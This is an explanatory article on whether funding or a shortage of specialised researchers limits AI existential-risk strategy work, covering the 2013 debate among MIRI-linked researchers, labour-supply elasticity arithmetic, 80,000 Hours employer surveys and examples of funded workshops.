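# Whether money or specialised researchers constrain AI existential-risk strategy work

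## AI strategy research and the 2013 dispute over funding it

AI strategy research is the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI. Researchers try to forecast how the technology will develop and work out which actions now would make a good outcome more likely. Many came to the field out of concern about existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Since at least 2013, they have disagreed about what holds the field back. Some think it lacks money, while others think it lacks people able and willing to do the work, so extra money would help little.

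Questions in AI strategy research include how soon machines will match human intelligence, how quickly they would improve after that, how well policymakers would handle their arrival, and how the world can avoid an arms race in AI. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), listed the arms-race question in *AI risk & opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a long public list of things he wanted to know. The list also included how to attract more money for reducing existential risk and how to make sure that a team building a safe AI keeps its altruistic intentions.

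AI strategy research differs from both technical safety research and policy advocacy. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) separated strategic research, which aims to clarify how the future is likely to unfold and what people can do about it, from "Friendly AI research", which aims to solve the mathematical and engineering problems of building a self-improving AI with humane values. Policy advocates press governments to adopt particular measures, while strategy researchers ask whether those measures would help.

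Very few people did this work for a living in 2013. MIRI, until recently called the Singularity Institute, was a small charity that had just moved most of its effort from strategy and outreach to technical research. At Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which closed in 2024, the philosopher Nick Bostrom was finishing his book *Superintelligence*. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) was just starting at Cambridge.

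MIRI's strategic and explanatory work for 2013 consisted of 12 papers and book chapters, 16 interviews with experts and 23 analytical blog posts. A short post typically took between 5 and 25 person-hours, and a long one between 10 and 60. All 23 posts together would have taken between 160 and 890 hours, less than half of one person's working year. One more researcher would have made a visible difference, if MIRI could have found and paid one.

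### Christiano's case for waiting

On 10 June 2013 Paul Christiano, then a graduate student in computer science at Berkeley and a research associate at MIRI, published *The best reason to give later*, a blog post about when altruists should give their money away (Christiano 2013). He noted that researchers had rigorously assessed only a small fraction of charitable opportunities and had found large gaps between the best and the worst of those. He expected similar gaps in speculative areas such as political advocacy, where nobody had yet measured them. A donor who waits for better information can therefore expect to find something better to fund.

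In an interview about the same argument, Stafforini's *Paul Christiano on cause prioritization*, Christiano said he would not be surprised if his best guess about where to give did several times more good in ten years' time. Even on modest assumptions, waiting does more good than giving now. If investments return 5 per cent a year, a dollar saved for ten years grows to $1.63. If the best charity known by then does three times as much good per dollar as the best one known today, that $1.63 does 4.9 times as much good as a dollar given now.

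Christiano himself acknowledged an obvious problem with the advice to wait, which is that nobody would learn anything if everybody followed it. Donors get most of their knowledge from somebody's investigations. But he thought that a small set of activities produced most of the learning, including the charity evaluator GiveWell, the Centre for Effective Altruism and some of MIRI's strategy work, and he exempted these from the advice. He judged that getting information faster was worth considerably more than money, and that most of the learning activities were underfunded. On AI in particular, he thought targeted strategy work was the most valuable research, because it would help people decide whether to invest much more heavily in the subject.

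The argument so far supports funding strategy research at once, but Christiano added a qualification that started the dispute. He saw a "significant deficit of human capital specialized for this problem", meaning a shortage of people who had the right background, were willing to do the work and were not already committed to doing it. Unless someone found new ways to recruit, he thought, these activities had limited room for more funding, the amount of extra money that an organisation or field could use well now. As an example of a new way, he suggested that funders could pay market wages (what a person could earn in the best comparable job elsewhere) to researchers from outside effective altruism (EA), the movement concerned with doing the most good per unit of effort.

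Christiano made the qualification in one sentence of *The best reason to give later*, gave no count of researchers to support it, and said he would return to the matter. It concerns research into how to do good generally. AI strategy is a special case of this, since MIRI described its strategic research as the part of such work that deals with superintelligence. If anything, the shortage should have been worse in AI strategy, because researchers there need to know about AI as well as about priorities in giving, but Christiano did not make that claim.

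Others in the movement disagreed that waiting to give was attractive. *Giving Now Currently Seems to Beat Giving Later* argued that donations could recruit future donors who would otherwise have given nothing, and so bring in more than an investment would earn. This is a reasonable response to a shortage of money, but it does much less to address a shortage of researchers. Christiano worried that movement-building might fail to inspire many strong researchers who would not otherwise have been interested.

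### Muehlhauser's list of things to buy

Muehlhauser, writing as "lukeprog", answered Christiano in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *How does MIRI know it has a medium probability of success*. Carl Shulman, a researcher at MIRI, replied there too. The exchange dates from the summer of 2013, because Muehlhauser quoted Christiano's June post and Shulman mentioned survey results due in September.

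Muehlhauser accepted nearly all of the argument. He too thought that learning and building the movement were the best use of resources for reducing AI risk. But he denied that there was nothing to spend the money on. He wrote that plenty could be spent even without paying market wages to outsiders, and he listed what it could buy.

Muehlhauser began with his own institute, MIRI, which could run more workshops and hire researchers who were both able and willing. The workshops, which MIRI expected to run for four to eight people at about $5,000 each, were on the mathematics of Friendly AI, so they count as strategy research only indirectly. Muehlhauser included them because people who attempt the technical problem find out how hard it is and which approaches look tractable. He made the point more fully in a meeting that October, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*.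 He expected to answer some strategic questions, such as how much more it takes to build a safe AI once one can build a powerful one, only by trying to build the systems.

He also argued that mathematics attracted exceptionally able people, some of whom then turned to strategy, and he was starting a reading group on Bostrom's draft to encourage them. Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student at the meeting, doubted that mathematicians had the best mix of skills for what MIRI wanted. Muehlhauser's case did not depend on the workshops, since his list continued with the words "even excluding this".

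With more cash, he continued, FHI and CSER could hold conferences on strategic questions and get people like Stuart Russell, a leading AI professor, and Richard Posner, an American judge who had written about catastrophic risks, to take part. Money can buy a few days of an expert's attention in this way, but others at MIRI thought that much more was necessary. When a reader of the same thread asked who might sit on an expert panel to judge MIRI's claims, Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher, suggested Peter Norvig but added that Norvig worked for Google and would be hard to pay enough. The writer of another reply thought the main difficulty was getting first-rate people to spend hundreds of hours on the arguments, and did not know how to get 400 hours from Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher.

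Data collection is where Muehlhauser's case looks best to an outsider. He had plenty of effective altruists who could do the labour-intensive gathering that much strategy work needs, he wrote, and he simply lacked the money to pay them. He gave examples:

- how fast different parts of AI were progressing
- how much money had gone into AI research and development in each decade since the 1960s
- how ripple effects had worked in history
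- more evidence of the kind in Katja Grace's 2013 report for MIRI, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*

Here he had the people and the tasks but lacked the money for wages. Grace's report is slight evidence for his view. MIRI noted that an earlier paper by Yudkowsky had made the report possible by setting out the question, but that MIRI had still had to commission it, which suggests that publishing the question was not enough to get the work done.

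Muehlhauser's remaining item was more researcher-hours at FHI, and he said lots of them were for sale. Shulman took this to mean hiring more academics and freeing existing staff from work on grants. Muehlhauser gave no figure for this item.

He had an interest in the answer because he was raising money as MIRI's executive director. MIRI's *2013 Summer Matching Challenge* (2013) offered to double gifts up to a total of $200,000 until 15 August. The drive closed with $400,000, which MIRI's *2013 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* called the largest fundraiser in its history. Someone in that position will tend to see uses for money, but much of the spending he listed would have gone to Oxford and Cambridge rather than MIRI. Christiano and Shulman also had ties to MIRI, so the disagreement was within a small group of people who largely shared the same assumptions.

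Muehlhauser's claim in the summer of 2013 that there was plenty of room for more funding fits awkwardly with what he had written a few months earlier. In April, in *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*, he said that strategy would get only a minority of the research budget, partly because valuable strategic research was "difficult to purchase". Very few people had the knowledge and analytic ability to do it, and newcomers struggled to catch up because nobody had clearly written up most of the existing analysis. (He later guessed that even Bostrom's book would cover only about a fifth of the work done at or near MIRI and FHI.) In May, in MIRI's *AGI Impact Experts and Friendly AI Experts*, he called MIRI, FHI and CSER funding-limited and also, to some degree, "person-limited". He did say that his views on MIRI's priorities had changed since April, but he did not say what had happened to the shortage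 of qualified people.

Christiano's and Muehlhauser's statements conflict less than they appear to, because most of what Muehlhauser wanted to fund did not require new strategists. The data gatherers could follow someone else's design, and FHI's extra hours would come partly from specialists it already employed. The shortage Christiano described could be real and Muehlhauser's list still worth funding, up to the point where the willing helpers and spare hours ran out. Neither man estimated where that point lay.

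### Shulman's higher bar

Carl Shulman was one of the few specialists in the field, and MIRI had allocated nearly all of his time in 2013 to strategic research. He replied that he largely agreed with Muehlhauser's list qualitatively, but that someone still had to show that these uses of money were better than the existing alternatives, or than waiting for others to enter the field and do things better.

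Shulman had just spent a month in England with effective altruists, and the donors he met were weighing several such alternatives, including donor-advised funds. A donor to such a fund gives money to the charity that administers it, claims tax relief immediately, and can recommend grants later, perhaps after years. The charity invests the money in the meantime. Fidelity, the American investment company, already offered a standard version, and Giving What We Can, an EA organisation, had set up a trust in Britain that could serve the same purpose. A post on Shulman's blog that December, *Off-cuff thoughts on GiveWell's 2013* (2013), pointed out that donors could use such a fund to keep an annual giving pledge while they waited for a better opportunity.

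Another reason Christiano recommended these funds was his worry that if altruists stopped giving, the movement would lose credibility and charities would stop believing that there was money for effective work. He thought a large, visible pool of savings, with occasional small grants, might keep most of the benefits of giving. Shulman wanted a "fund for the future" to also announce its standards publicly, so that people could start new projects that met them outside the existing organisations. Donors who doubted MIRI, FHI and CSER had few other places to give. Shulman's proposal would have helped with this problem, which Muehlhauser's list does not address.

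Muehlhauser liked the idea and asked whether anyone had written the standards. Nobody had, and Shulman reported that there had mostly been discussions so far and that the British trust worked mainly as a short-term holding account. Muehlhauser also argued for speed, and Shulman agreed, because causes with good evidence tend to attract large funders and researchers could bring in that funding earlier by producing the evidence quickly.

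The argument for speed depends on how much evidence a given amount of research yields, and Muehlhauser's own estimate was low. In MIRI's review of the year, he wrote that it might take ten PhD theses' worth of work to get a 2:1 update on one strategically important variable. That much evidence would raise a person's confidence in a claim from 50 per cent to 67 per cent. He thought the stakes justified the effort anyway. Nobody in the exchange worked out whether they justified so much work for that much evidence, which a donor comparing strategy research with a fund that waits would want to know.

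### Whether GiveWell kept its pay low

The thread also contained a smaller disagreement about pay at GiveWell, which was hiring researchers slowly although it was not short of money. Muehlhauser's impression, which he said could be wrong, was that its managers preferred to offer lower salaries than they needed to because they wanted recruits who were loyal to the cause. He wished they would pay more and grow faster. Shulman agreed that a lack of funding was clearly not limiting GiveWell. He was less confident about the salaries, but found it quite plausible that they were a significant factor. Neither man cited a pay figure or a statement from GiveWell, so this remains an informed guess about an organisation that mostly studied other causes.

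Christiano concluded from an apparent shortage of suitable people that learning projects would have trouble using more money. If Muehlhauser's guess about GiveWell was right, its pay policy may have caused part of that apparent shortage. An employer who sets pay low to screen for commitment will have unspent money and unfilled posts even if many capable researchers would have come for a higher wage.

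## How to tell whether money or people is the constraint

Some ideas from economics help to tell a real shortage of researchers from one that low pay has caused.

An organisation's binding constraint is the input whose increase would raise output most for its cost, given its other inputs. For example, an institute with one researcher and ten desks gains nothing from an eleventh desk. Money is hard to judge this way because it is useful only for what it buys, so the test is what happens when a funder spends money to get more researchers.

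Whether money or people is the constraint depends on two quantities. A researcher's shadow price is what one more researcher is worth to an organisation, which may differ a lot from the salary. Supply elasticity is the percentage rise in the number of people willing to do a job when its pay rises by one per cent. A 10 per cent raise brings in about 5 per cent more people at an elasticity of 0.5, and about a third more at an elasticity of 3.

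### What a doubled budget buys

Suppose a field has 100 researchers who earn $100,000 each, and donors double its budget from $10 million to $20 million. Employers raise pay to attract more researchers until the new money runs out. If the elasticity of researcher supply is 0.5, pay settles near $159,000 and headcount near 126. If it is 3, pay settles near $119,000 and headcount near 168.

In general, if the elasticity is e and pay rises by a factor of r, the number of willing people rises by a factor of r^e. The wage bill is pay times headcount, so it rises by a factor of r × r^e = r^(1+e). Since the budget has doubled, r^(1+e) = 2, so r = 2^(1/(1+e)) and headcount rises by a factor of r^e = 2^(e/(1+e)).

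| Elasticity | Pay after doubling | Headcount after doubling | New money per extra researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200,000 | 100 | no extra researchers |
| 0.2 | $178,000 | 112 | $816,000 |
| 0.5 | $159,000 | 126 | $385,000 |
| 1 | $141,000 | 141 | $241,000 |
| 3 | $119,000 | 168 | $147,000 |

If the elasticity is 0.5, each extra researcher earns $159,000 but costs donors $385,000, because $5.9 million of the new $10 million goes to raises for the hundred people who already worked there. If the elasticity is 3, those raises take only $1.9 million.

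The formula assumes that everyone earns the same. If employers could pay each newcomer just enough to attract them and leave the original hundred on $100,000, the same $10 million would raise headcount to about 159 at an elasticity of 0.5 and about 189 at an elasticity of 3. Contractors and one-off grants come closer to this than staff jobs, where colleagues compare salaries. The formula also assumes that the newcomers are as good as the first hundred and that they have had time to respond. A doubled budget may do little in its first year, before anyone new has trained, and much more over ten years.

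### Evidence from scientists' pay

Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, used the same arithmetic to criticise American policy. Research spending is the number of researchers multiplied by their average wage, so spending can rise without any increase in the number of researchers. Romer thought the government had spent twenty years subsidising firms' demand for scientists and engineers without checking whether universities would train more of them. One reason they might not is that students had little idea what scientists earned. Romer had an assistant ask sixty leading graduate programmes in science and engineering for information, and none sent figures on their graduates' salaries, even after a second request. Seven of ten business schools sent theirs after the first request.

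The main evidence that higher pay absorbs research money comes from Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), which compared scientists' wages with changes in federal research spending. During the defence build-up between 1980 and 1984, that spending rose by 11 per cent as a share of the economy. By Goolsbee's estimates, as Romer reported them, this raised physicists' wages by 6.2 per cent and aeronautical engineers' by 5 per cent. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well research subsidies work may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. He also pointed out that private firms had to pay the higher wages too, so government money crowded out some of their research.

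If the wage bill for these scientists also rose by 11 per cent, the formula above gives an elasticity of about 0.7 for physicists and 1.1 for aeronautical engineers. This assumption is crude, since private employers paid many of the scientists and defence money did not spread evenly. But it suggests that roughly half of the extra money went on higher pay in the short run.

Over longer periods, the number of scientists does respond to funding. *Retreating from Science* studies the US Department of Defense's cuts to university research funding, which reached nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s. After the cuts, the number of university scientists, PhDs and research output all fell, and early-career scientists who had held defence money were more likely than their peers to leave universities. But the number of scientists may respond more slowly to funding increases, because people can leave a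 field faster than they can train for it.

A more recent estimate, also of growth, comes from *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists?* (Dugoua, Gerarden and colleagues, 2025), which studies the US Department of Energy. The department asks Congress for a sum for each technology and usually gets a different one. The paper predicts the sums Congress would grant from the department's requests and from which parties held power, and treats the unexplained remainder as luck. In its preliminary results, 1 per cent more funding led to 0.2 to 0.4 per cent more PhD dissertations on the technology. At that rate, doubling the funding would produce 15 to 32 per cent more dissertations, and each additional one would cost $3–6 million. That cost is for the whole research programme, which also produces patents and papers, so it is a poor guide to the cost of recruiting one person.

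AI strategy employers can also recruit researchers from other fields. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used data from the US National Institutes of Health to estimate how much money it takes to change a scientist's topic. Even a small change took a substantial amount, although the study found that the expense might pay for itself because more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) found that scientists who won energy grants shifted their publications towards the subject of the grant, compared with similar scientists who had not won one. The shift was largest for grants from ARPA-E, an agency that aims to attract newcomers to clean energy, and smaller when the call for proposals was general.

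None of these studies covers AI strategy researchers, and it is unclear whether the elasticity for them would be higher or lower. Physics was already a large field in 1980, and a defence programme that needed physicists had to bid for many of those already working. AI strategy is tiny next to economics or political science, so even a small fraction of the people in those fields would be a large intake, and the elasticity could be well above 1. But if only people who have spent years on the questions can do the work, it could be close to zero for several years. The elasticity depends heavily on who counts as qualified, which is partly up to employers.

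### The "talent gap" and the objection to it

The best-known argument that EA lacked people more than money is *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*, published in 2015 by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. It defined a cause as short of a type of worker if adding one such worker, on a salary, would create much more progress than adding money equal to the salary. It also put this in terms of elasticities, with output in such a cause responding much more to the talent than to the funding needed to hire that talent at market rates.

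AI safety, including technical work, was one of 80,000 Hours' examples. FHI and CSER had raised large academic grants but might not be able to fill the posts. Elon Musk had given $10 million through the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from technology. The foundation Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, which it thought was enough to fund the remaining good proposals. 80,000 Hours argued that higher salaries would not help much, because the skills took many years to acquire and few people were interested. In other words, it claimed that the supply of researchers was inelastic, but it did not estimate the elasticity. It also mentioned funders who held back because they doubted that anyone could make progress on the problem, a doubt that neither money nor recruits would have directly resolved.

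An economist might object that if an employer could end a talent shortage by paying more, the shortage is really one of money. If an institute cannot hire a researcher for $100,000 a year but could for $200,000, it is short $100,000 a year.

Judging the objection requires knowing the full cost of another researcher. When everyone earns the same, this is the salary multiplied by (1 + 1/e), where e is the elasticity of labour supply, because the employer must also raise everybody else's pay. In the worked example, the first additional researcher costs about $133,000 at an elasticity of 3 and $300,000 at an elasticity of 0.5. Suppose that one more researcher would be worth $200,000 a year to the employer. At an elasticity of 3, the employer should hire, and if it does not, it probably lacks the money. At an elasticity of 0.5, it should not hire however much money it has, because the recruit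 would cost more than the work is worth. It would still gladly hire another researcher who applied at the ordinary salary, so the shortage in that case is of people, and the objection fails.

This also shows that the 2015 definition is too broad, since it would give a talent gap to almost any employer that has to raise pay to grow. An employer that faces an elasticity of 0.5, and has all the money it can use, will sensibly stop recruiting when one more researcher is worth three times the salary. Another worker at the usual salary would then be worth far more to it than the salary, so it has a talent gap by the definition. A stricter definition from later in the same debate counts an organisation as short of talent only if it already offers competitive pay and still cannot easily find the people it needs.

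Employers gave mixed reasons for not paying more. In 2017, 80,000 Hours asked leaders of EA organisations what they would do if they tried to spend more on attracting talent, and published the anonymous answers in *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* One guessed that raising salaries by 50 per cent might bring about 10 per cent more hiring, an elasticity of about 0.2. Another thought that qualified people did not exist, and a third faced institutional limits on pay. Several worried about resentment among existing staff, or about the cost of giving them the same raise. But one would have raised salaries and spent more on recruiting, because many good candidates probably did not know about the jobs, and another wanted more training programmes with proper salaries.

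Some of these answers describe shortages that money could fix. Others describe a rule or preference about pay, and extra donations don't help an employer that has decided not to use them to raise pay. One respondent thought that plenty of people could eventually do the work, and that the difficulty was learning to trust and train them. A larger budget would help there only if it freed someone to do the training. Money is clearly the constraint when an employer has candidates it would hire tomorrow at its current pay but has no budget for them, as Muehlhauser said of his data gatherers in 2013.

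### From talent to particular skills

By late 2018 80,000 Hours thought that its own phrase had caused confusion, partly because readers took it to mean that any talented person could get a job. It listed the misunderstandings and recommended that people stop talking about talent in general and name the skill that a field lacks. For work on AI it named four kinds of people:

- machine-learning researchers who understand safety, especially those able to define new lines of work
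- people who can run a small non-profit or an academic institute
- policy experts who could hold influential government posts and who care about the issue
- strategy and policy researchers able to do "disentanglement research", which is the work of turning vague, interlocking questions into ones that other researchers can study

Strategy work can be short of people who can do disentanglement research and still have a surplus of people who could answer a well-defined question once someone had written it down. Higher pay could also increase the supply of one group much more than the other. A funder who hears only that the field is short of talent might raise everyone's pay, and most of the money would then go to people who were never scarce.

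80,000 Hours also said that an organisation may lack both money and skills if it has a simple plan that needs many rare and expensive staff. One that lacks managers, or a clear idea of what to do next, may lack neither. It gave the example of an employer with ten equally paid staff that raises salaries by 10 per cent to attract an eleventh. The newcomer effectively costs about double the old salary, because the raises for the other ten add up to a whole salary. (The elasticity in this example is 1.) 80,000 Hours still thought that an organisation short of a particular role should seriously consider raising its pay.

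### What employers said a recent hire was worth

One can also try to measure the shadow price by asking employers. 80,000 Hours first surveyed 16 organisations in 2016 and published the results in *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017). It then changed its questions and surveyed 38 people in 2017 and 37 in 2018. *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) reports the later results.

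In both years, leaders thought of a typical recent hire, senior or junior, and named the sum they would need that day to be indifferent to doing without them for three years. The wording of the loss changed. In 2017 the leaders imagined the recruit "not having been available for you or anyone to hire" for three more years. In 2018 they imagined "that person having to stop working for you or anyone" for the next three. Between 23 and 27 people answered each version, and their answers varied enormously:

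| Hire | Year | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 2017 | $500,000 | $1.0 million | $19 million |
| Senior | 2018 | $380,000 | $3.0 million | $20 million |
| Junior | 2017 | $30,000 | $250,000 | $1.0 million |
| Junior | 2018 | $60,000 | $450,000 | $3.2 million |

80,000 Hours considered the results for the two years very similar, although the median for a senior hire had tripled. The new wording may account for some of that increase, because an employer who loses a trained director has a vacancy to fill, while one whose recruit was never available might have hired somebody else.

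In 2018, eighteen people also said how much Open Philanthropy should pay to immediately add to the community someone who could get a job on an AI strategy research team at OpenAI, DeepMind or FHI. The median was $1.43 million and the mean was $3.95 million, with a tenth of answers at or below $190,000 and a tenth at or above $10 million. The median for a technical safety researcher was $2.5 million. These sums cover a whole career and depend on how each respondent thought the foundation would otherwise have used the money. Someone who imagined a cut in that year's grants for AI work would give a lower figure than someone who imagined a cut in global health spending decades later.

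The rest of the survey is weaker evidence about strategy research, because most respondents worked on other things. The 2018 group included two people from FHI and one each from MIRI, CSER and AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI. Others ran animal charities, health charities or the movement's own institutions. Respondents as a group rated how much a lack of talent held them back at 2.8 out of 4, and a lack of funding at 1.5.

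In 2017, leaders also compared doubling their funding with doubling their pool of applicants, adjusted for quality. On average, weighted by organisation size, they expected 28 per cent more good from the money and 49 per cent more from the applicants. The binding constraint is the input that adds most for its cost, so these figures can't identify it without the cost of each doubling. A donor knows what doubling a budget costs, but nobody said what it would cost to double the number of good applicants.

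### Why the next hire may be worth much less

Readers soon noticed that organisations which valued a junior employee at hundreds of thousands of dollars were hiring slowly and turning away people who looked qualified. 80,000 Hours explained in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire* (2018) that it had asked about the value of hires who had already proved successful. An employer deciding whether to recruit does not know who will apply or whether the person hired will do well. Senior staff have to find, select and train the new employee, then spend months learning how far they can trust them. Small organisations can absorb only a few new people a year, and a bad hire can undo the work of several good ones.

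A successful junior hire was worth $450,000 according to the median answer in the 2018 survey. If a hiring round takes $100,000 worth of senior staff time and half of recruits leave before doing anything useful, then before the round begins the next hire has an expected value of $125,000 (half of $450,000, minus the $100,000). Each of the employer's past successful hires is still worth $450,000. Only the $450,000 comes from the survey, but even mild assumptions about failure produce a large gap between the two values.

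Differences between candidates can matter just as much. A 2019 summary of the debate, 80,000 Hours' *why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?*, gives an example in which each employee takes up $100,000 of a manager's time a year. Three candidates would produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 of value a year, so after subtracting the manager's time they add $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The best candidate produces only 36 per cent more than the runner-up but is worth five times as much to the employer, who may reasonably hire one person and reject two who could do the job.

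The answers may also reflect how little the respondents needed more money. An organisation that can raise funds whenever it wants will ask for an enormous sum before giving up a colleague, because it has no good use for the money. 80,000 Hours doubted that many respondents had imagined passing the money on to someone else. It also thought that most had answered after a couple of minutes and that mistakes had probably inflated the figures. Still, it did not find the figures absurd. GiveWell moved about $100 million a year with about 25 employees, or $4 million each, so someone who improved its recommendations by a few per cent could be worth millions over three years.

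The person who wrote the survey question admitted, in the discussion under *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire*, that its framing was probably a mistake. The surveys support the conclusion that leaders valued their existing colleagues at far more than their salaries. They do not measure the value of an additional recruit, the shadow price a donor would need to know to decide whether to fund one.

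### The 2026 summit

Many leaders still believe that people are scarcer than money. In February 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed attendees of its Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. A summary of the results, written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 and checked by the organisers, listed points of broad agreement at the event, including that talent, not funding, currently constrains AI safety.

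The survey's 59 respondents answered questions about the probability of existential catastrophe, the arrival date of human-level AI, and which risks and fields deserved more resources, but not about whether money or people was the constraint. The claim about talent came from memos that attendees had written for one another, and the summary does not give the number of memos for or against it. The claim was also about AI safety as a whole, so it could be true of technical research and false of strategy, or the reverse. One respondent commented that efforts to bring in experienced people who could start and lead organisations mattered much more than further efforts aimed at juniors.

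Critics questioned who was at the meeting. One argued that the organisers had chosen people partly for their agreement with a particular set of views, pointed them to memos by prominent members of the same circle, then polled them and presented the results as the opinion of the field's leaders. He guessed that the circle represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another critic named groups with different views, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee replied that about half of these groups were decently represented. The organisers accepted that a meeting on existential risk selects for certain beliefs, but said attendees' votes had soon determined which memos got attention.

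The critics focused mostly on the survey's findings about risks, but the selection of guests also matters for the claim about talent. People who lead established organisations have usually raised money successfully, and they spend much of their time trying to hire. Someone with a good research plan and no funder is less likely to be invited. Other surveys have also had trouble reaching people outside such meetings. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* drew on 25 people at an invitation-only event, and a shorter version for other organisations got only seven replies.

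### Crowded hiring rounds

Job-seekers describe a different market. One wrote on the movement's forum that every new role on the 80,000 Hours job board seemed to attract hundreds of applicants, many with elite credentials, and asked how a field with so many candidates could be neglected. This was only an impression, but employers had reported something similar years earlier. 80,000 Hours said in 2018 that it knew of positions that had recently been hard to fill but now drew so many good applicants that employers could not tell which were best. A year later it estimated that any one application had less than a 10 per cent chance of success, and that about 20 EA organisations had roughly 20 to 40 openings a year between them.

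The manager of the job board answered that applicants often have excellent credentials but don't fit the role, which may require an unusual combination of skills and a lot of background knowledge. He added that a cause can need more people while its organisations lack the managers to take them on. His first point is consistent with a real shortage of specialists, because applicants who lack the necessary skill don't relieve it, however many apply. The job-seeker objected that any employer with 300 good applicants can hold out for a perfect match, and that employers in a hurry train people who are nearly right, as technology companies did during the pandemic.

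A reader of *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire* had already suggested how to reconcile the two accounts. For senior roles, such as running a research group, organisations would hire nearly everyone who met the standard, but few people did. For junior roles, there were more good candidates than anyone could supervise. If that is right, the shortage of senior people also limits how many juniors organisations can take on, which is why a hiring round for research assistants can be crowded.

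Application numbers alone cannot show whether money or people is the constraint, because they don't measure how suitable the candidates who just missed out were. An employer could learn more by asking whether it would hire its runner-up if a donor paid for both the salary and a supervisor. If it would, it lacks money; if it would still refuse, it lacks suitable people; and if it wants the runner-up but can't find a supervisor at any reasonable salary, it lacks managers. The job-seeker thought that funders should pay for middle managers and training if organisations lacked those. In the 2018 survey, though, management tied with operations as the skill that most leaders expected their own organisations to need over the next five years, so a funder who tried to pay for managers would have been competing for people who were already scarce.

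## Paying for workshops and data collection

Two items on Muehlhauser's 2013 list looked easy to buy. Experts would come to a conference if somebody paid for it, and effective altruists he knew would gather data for a wage. Funders have since paid for both. Much of the early work went through AI Impacts, a small research group that Katja Grace and Paul Christiano founded in 2014, according to EA Forum's *AI Impacts*. Christiano had thought strategy research valuable but doubted that it could absorb much more money. Within about a year of saying so, he was helping to start the group.

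### An afternoon workshop in Berkeley

On 26 January 2015 AI Impacts held a workshop on "multipolar" scenarios, in which many agents have similar influence after advanced AI arrives. Robin Hanson, an economist who was studying what society would look like if software copies of human brains did most of the work, helped to run it. The invitation, *Event* (Grace, 2015), offered two to three hours of discussion in a private house, with tea, coffee and snacks. A meeting like this costs almost no money and mainly requires an afternoon of each participant's time.

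The aim was to identify promising, concrete research projects. About two weeks later, AI Impacts published its *List of multipolar research projects*, which has 31 entries in no order of priority. It marked 11 as concrete, meaning they were more likely to come with specific questions and feasible methods. One was to find out how software companies gain and lose a lead over their competitors, as a guide to how AI developers might. Another was to check whether the control and detection systems used for nuclear and biological weapons could work for AI. Many of the other entries were very broad, such as the future of democracy in a world where anyone with enough resources can quickly create more agents.

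Grace had already suggested nine projects in the invitation, and all nine reappear on the list in some form. By a rough matching, they account for seven of the 11 concrete entries. The afternoon produced about 20 more entries, but only four were concrete. So most of the projects concrete enough to start the next day came from the organisers' preparation.

Grace (2015), in *Multipolar research questions*, hoped that the list would inspire people who were thinking of applying for new grants from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). It is unclear whether any applicant took a project from it. The clearest examples of work on the list's topics come from the people who ran the workshop:

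- Hanson was already writing a book on brain emulations, which the list mentions as under way. It came out in 2016 as *The Age of Em*.
- Hanson also sent Open Philanthropy a proposal for a three-year analysis of a multipolar scenario in which AI grows out of a fairly steady accumulation of software tools. The list has nearly the same scenario, in which AI is much like contemporary software.
- AI Impacts partly took up a question about how far progress in AI depends on significant new ideas, which the list suggested putting to AI researchers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked them how much slower the past decade's progress would have been with half as much of each of five inputs. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed it most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would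 have slowed it least.

Hanson would probably have done his projects without the workshop. The list seems to have described work that a few specialists were going to do anyway, and a good deal that nobody has obviously done since. That is a modest return, but the workshop was very cheap.

### A two-day workshop that led to a report

A better example of a useful workshop is the one behind *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how criminals, states and terrorists might misuse AI. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) hosted it in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired it and invited experts in cybersecurity, counter-terrorism, law enforcement, and AI safety and governance. They asked the participants to consider risks such as automated hacking and targeted propaganda.

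The workshop first produced a research agenda. The full 100-page report, by 26 authors from 14 institutions, came out a year later. *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* (Cussins, 2018) describes it as the result of the workshop "followed by months of research". If each author had spent just one month on it, the total would be more than two years of work. Funding a workshop's rooms and flights therefore pays for only the start of such a report.

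Even the meeting itself can use a lot of specialists' time. If twenty specialists each spend 16 hours at a two-day workshop, they use 320 hours, not counting the time to prepare talks or write anything up. That is between a third and twice the time that all of MIRI's analytical blog posts in 2013 would have taken.

A workshop is much easier to justify when most of the guests come from other fields. A counter-terrorism expert who spends two days in Oxford would not otherwise have been working on AI strategy, so the field loses none of its own research time and gains knowledge it lacks. Money can buy those two days, but it is much harder to hire organisers who can choose the questions, work out who could help answer them, explain the background to newcomers, and judge which answers matter. Brundage and Avin did much of this work and were also the report's corresponding authors.

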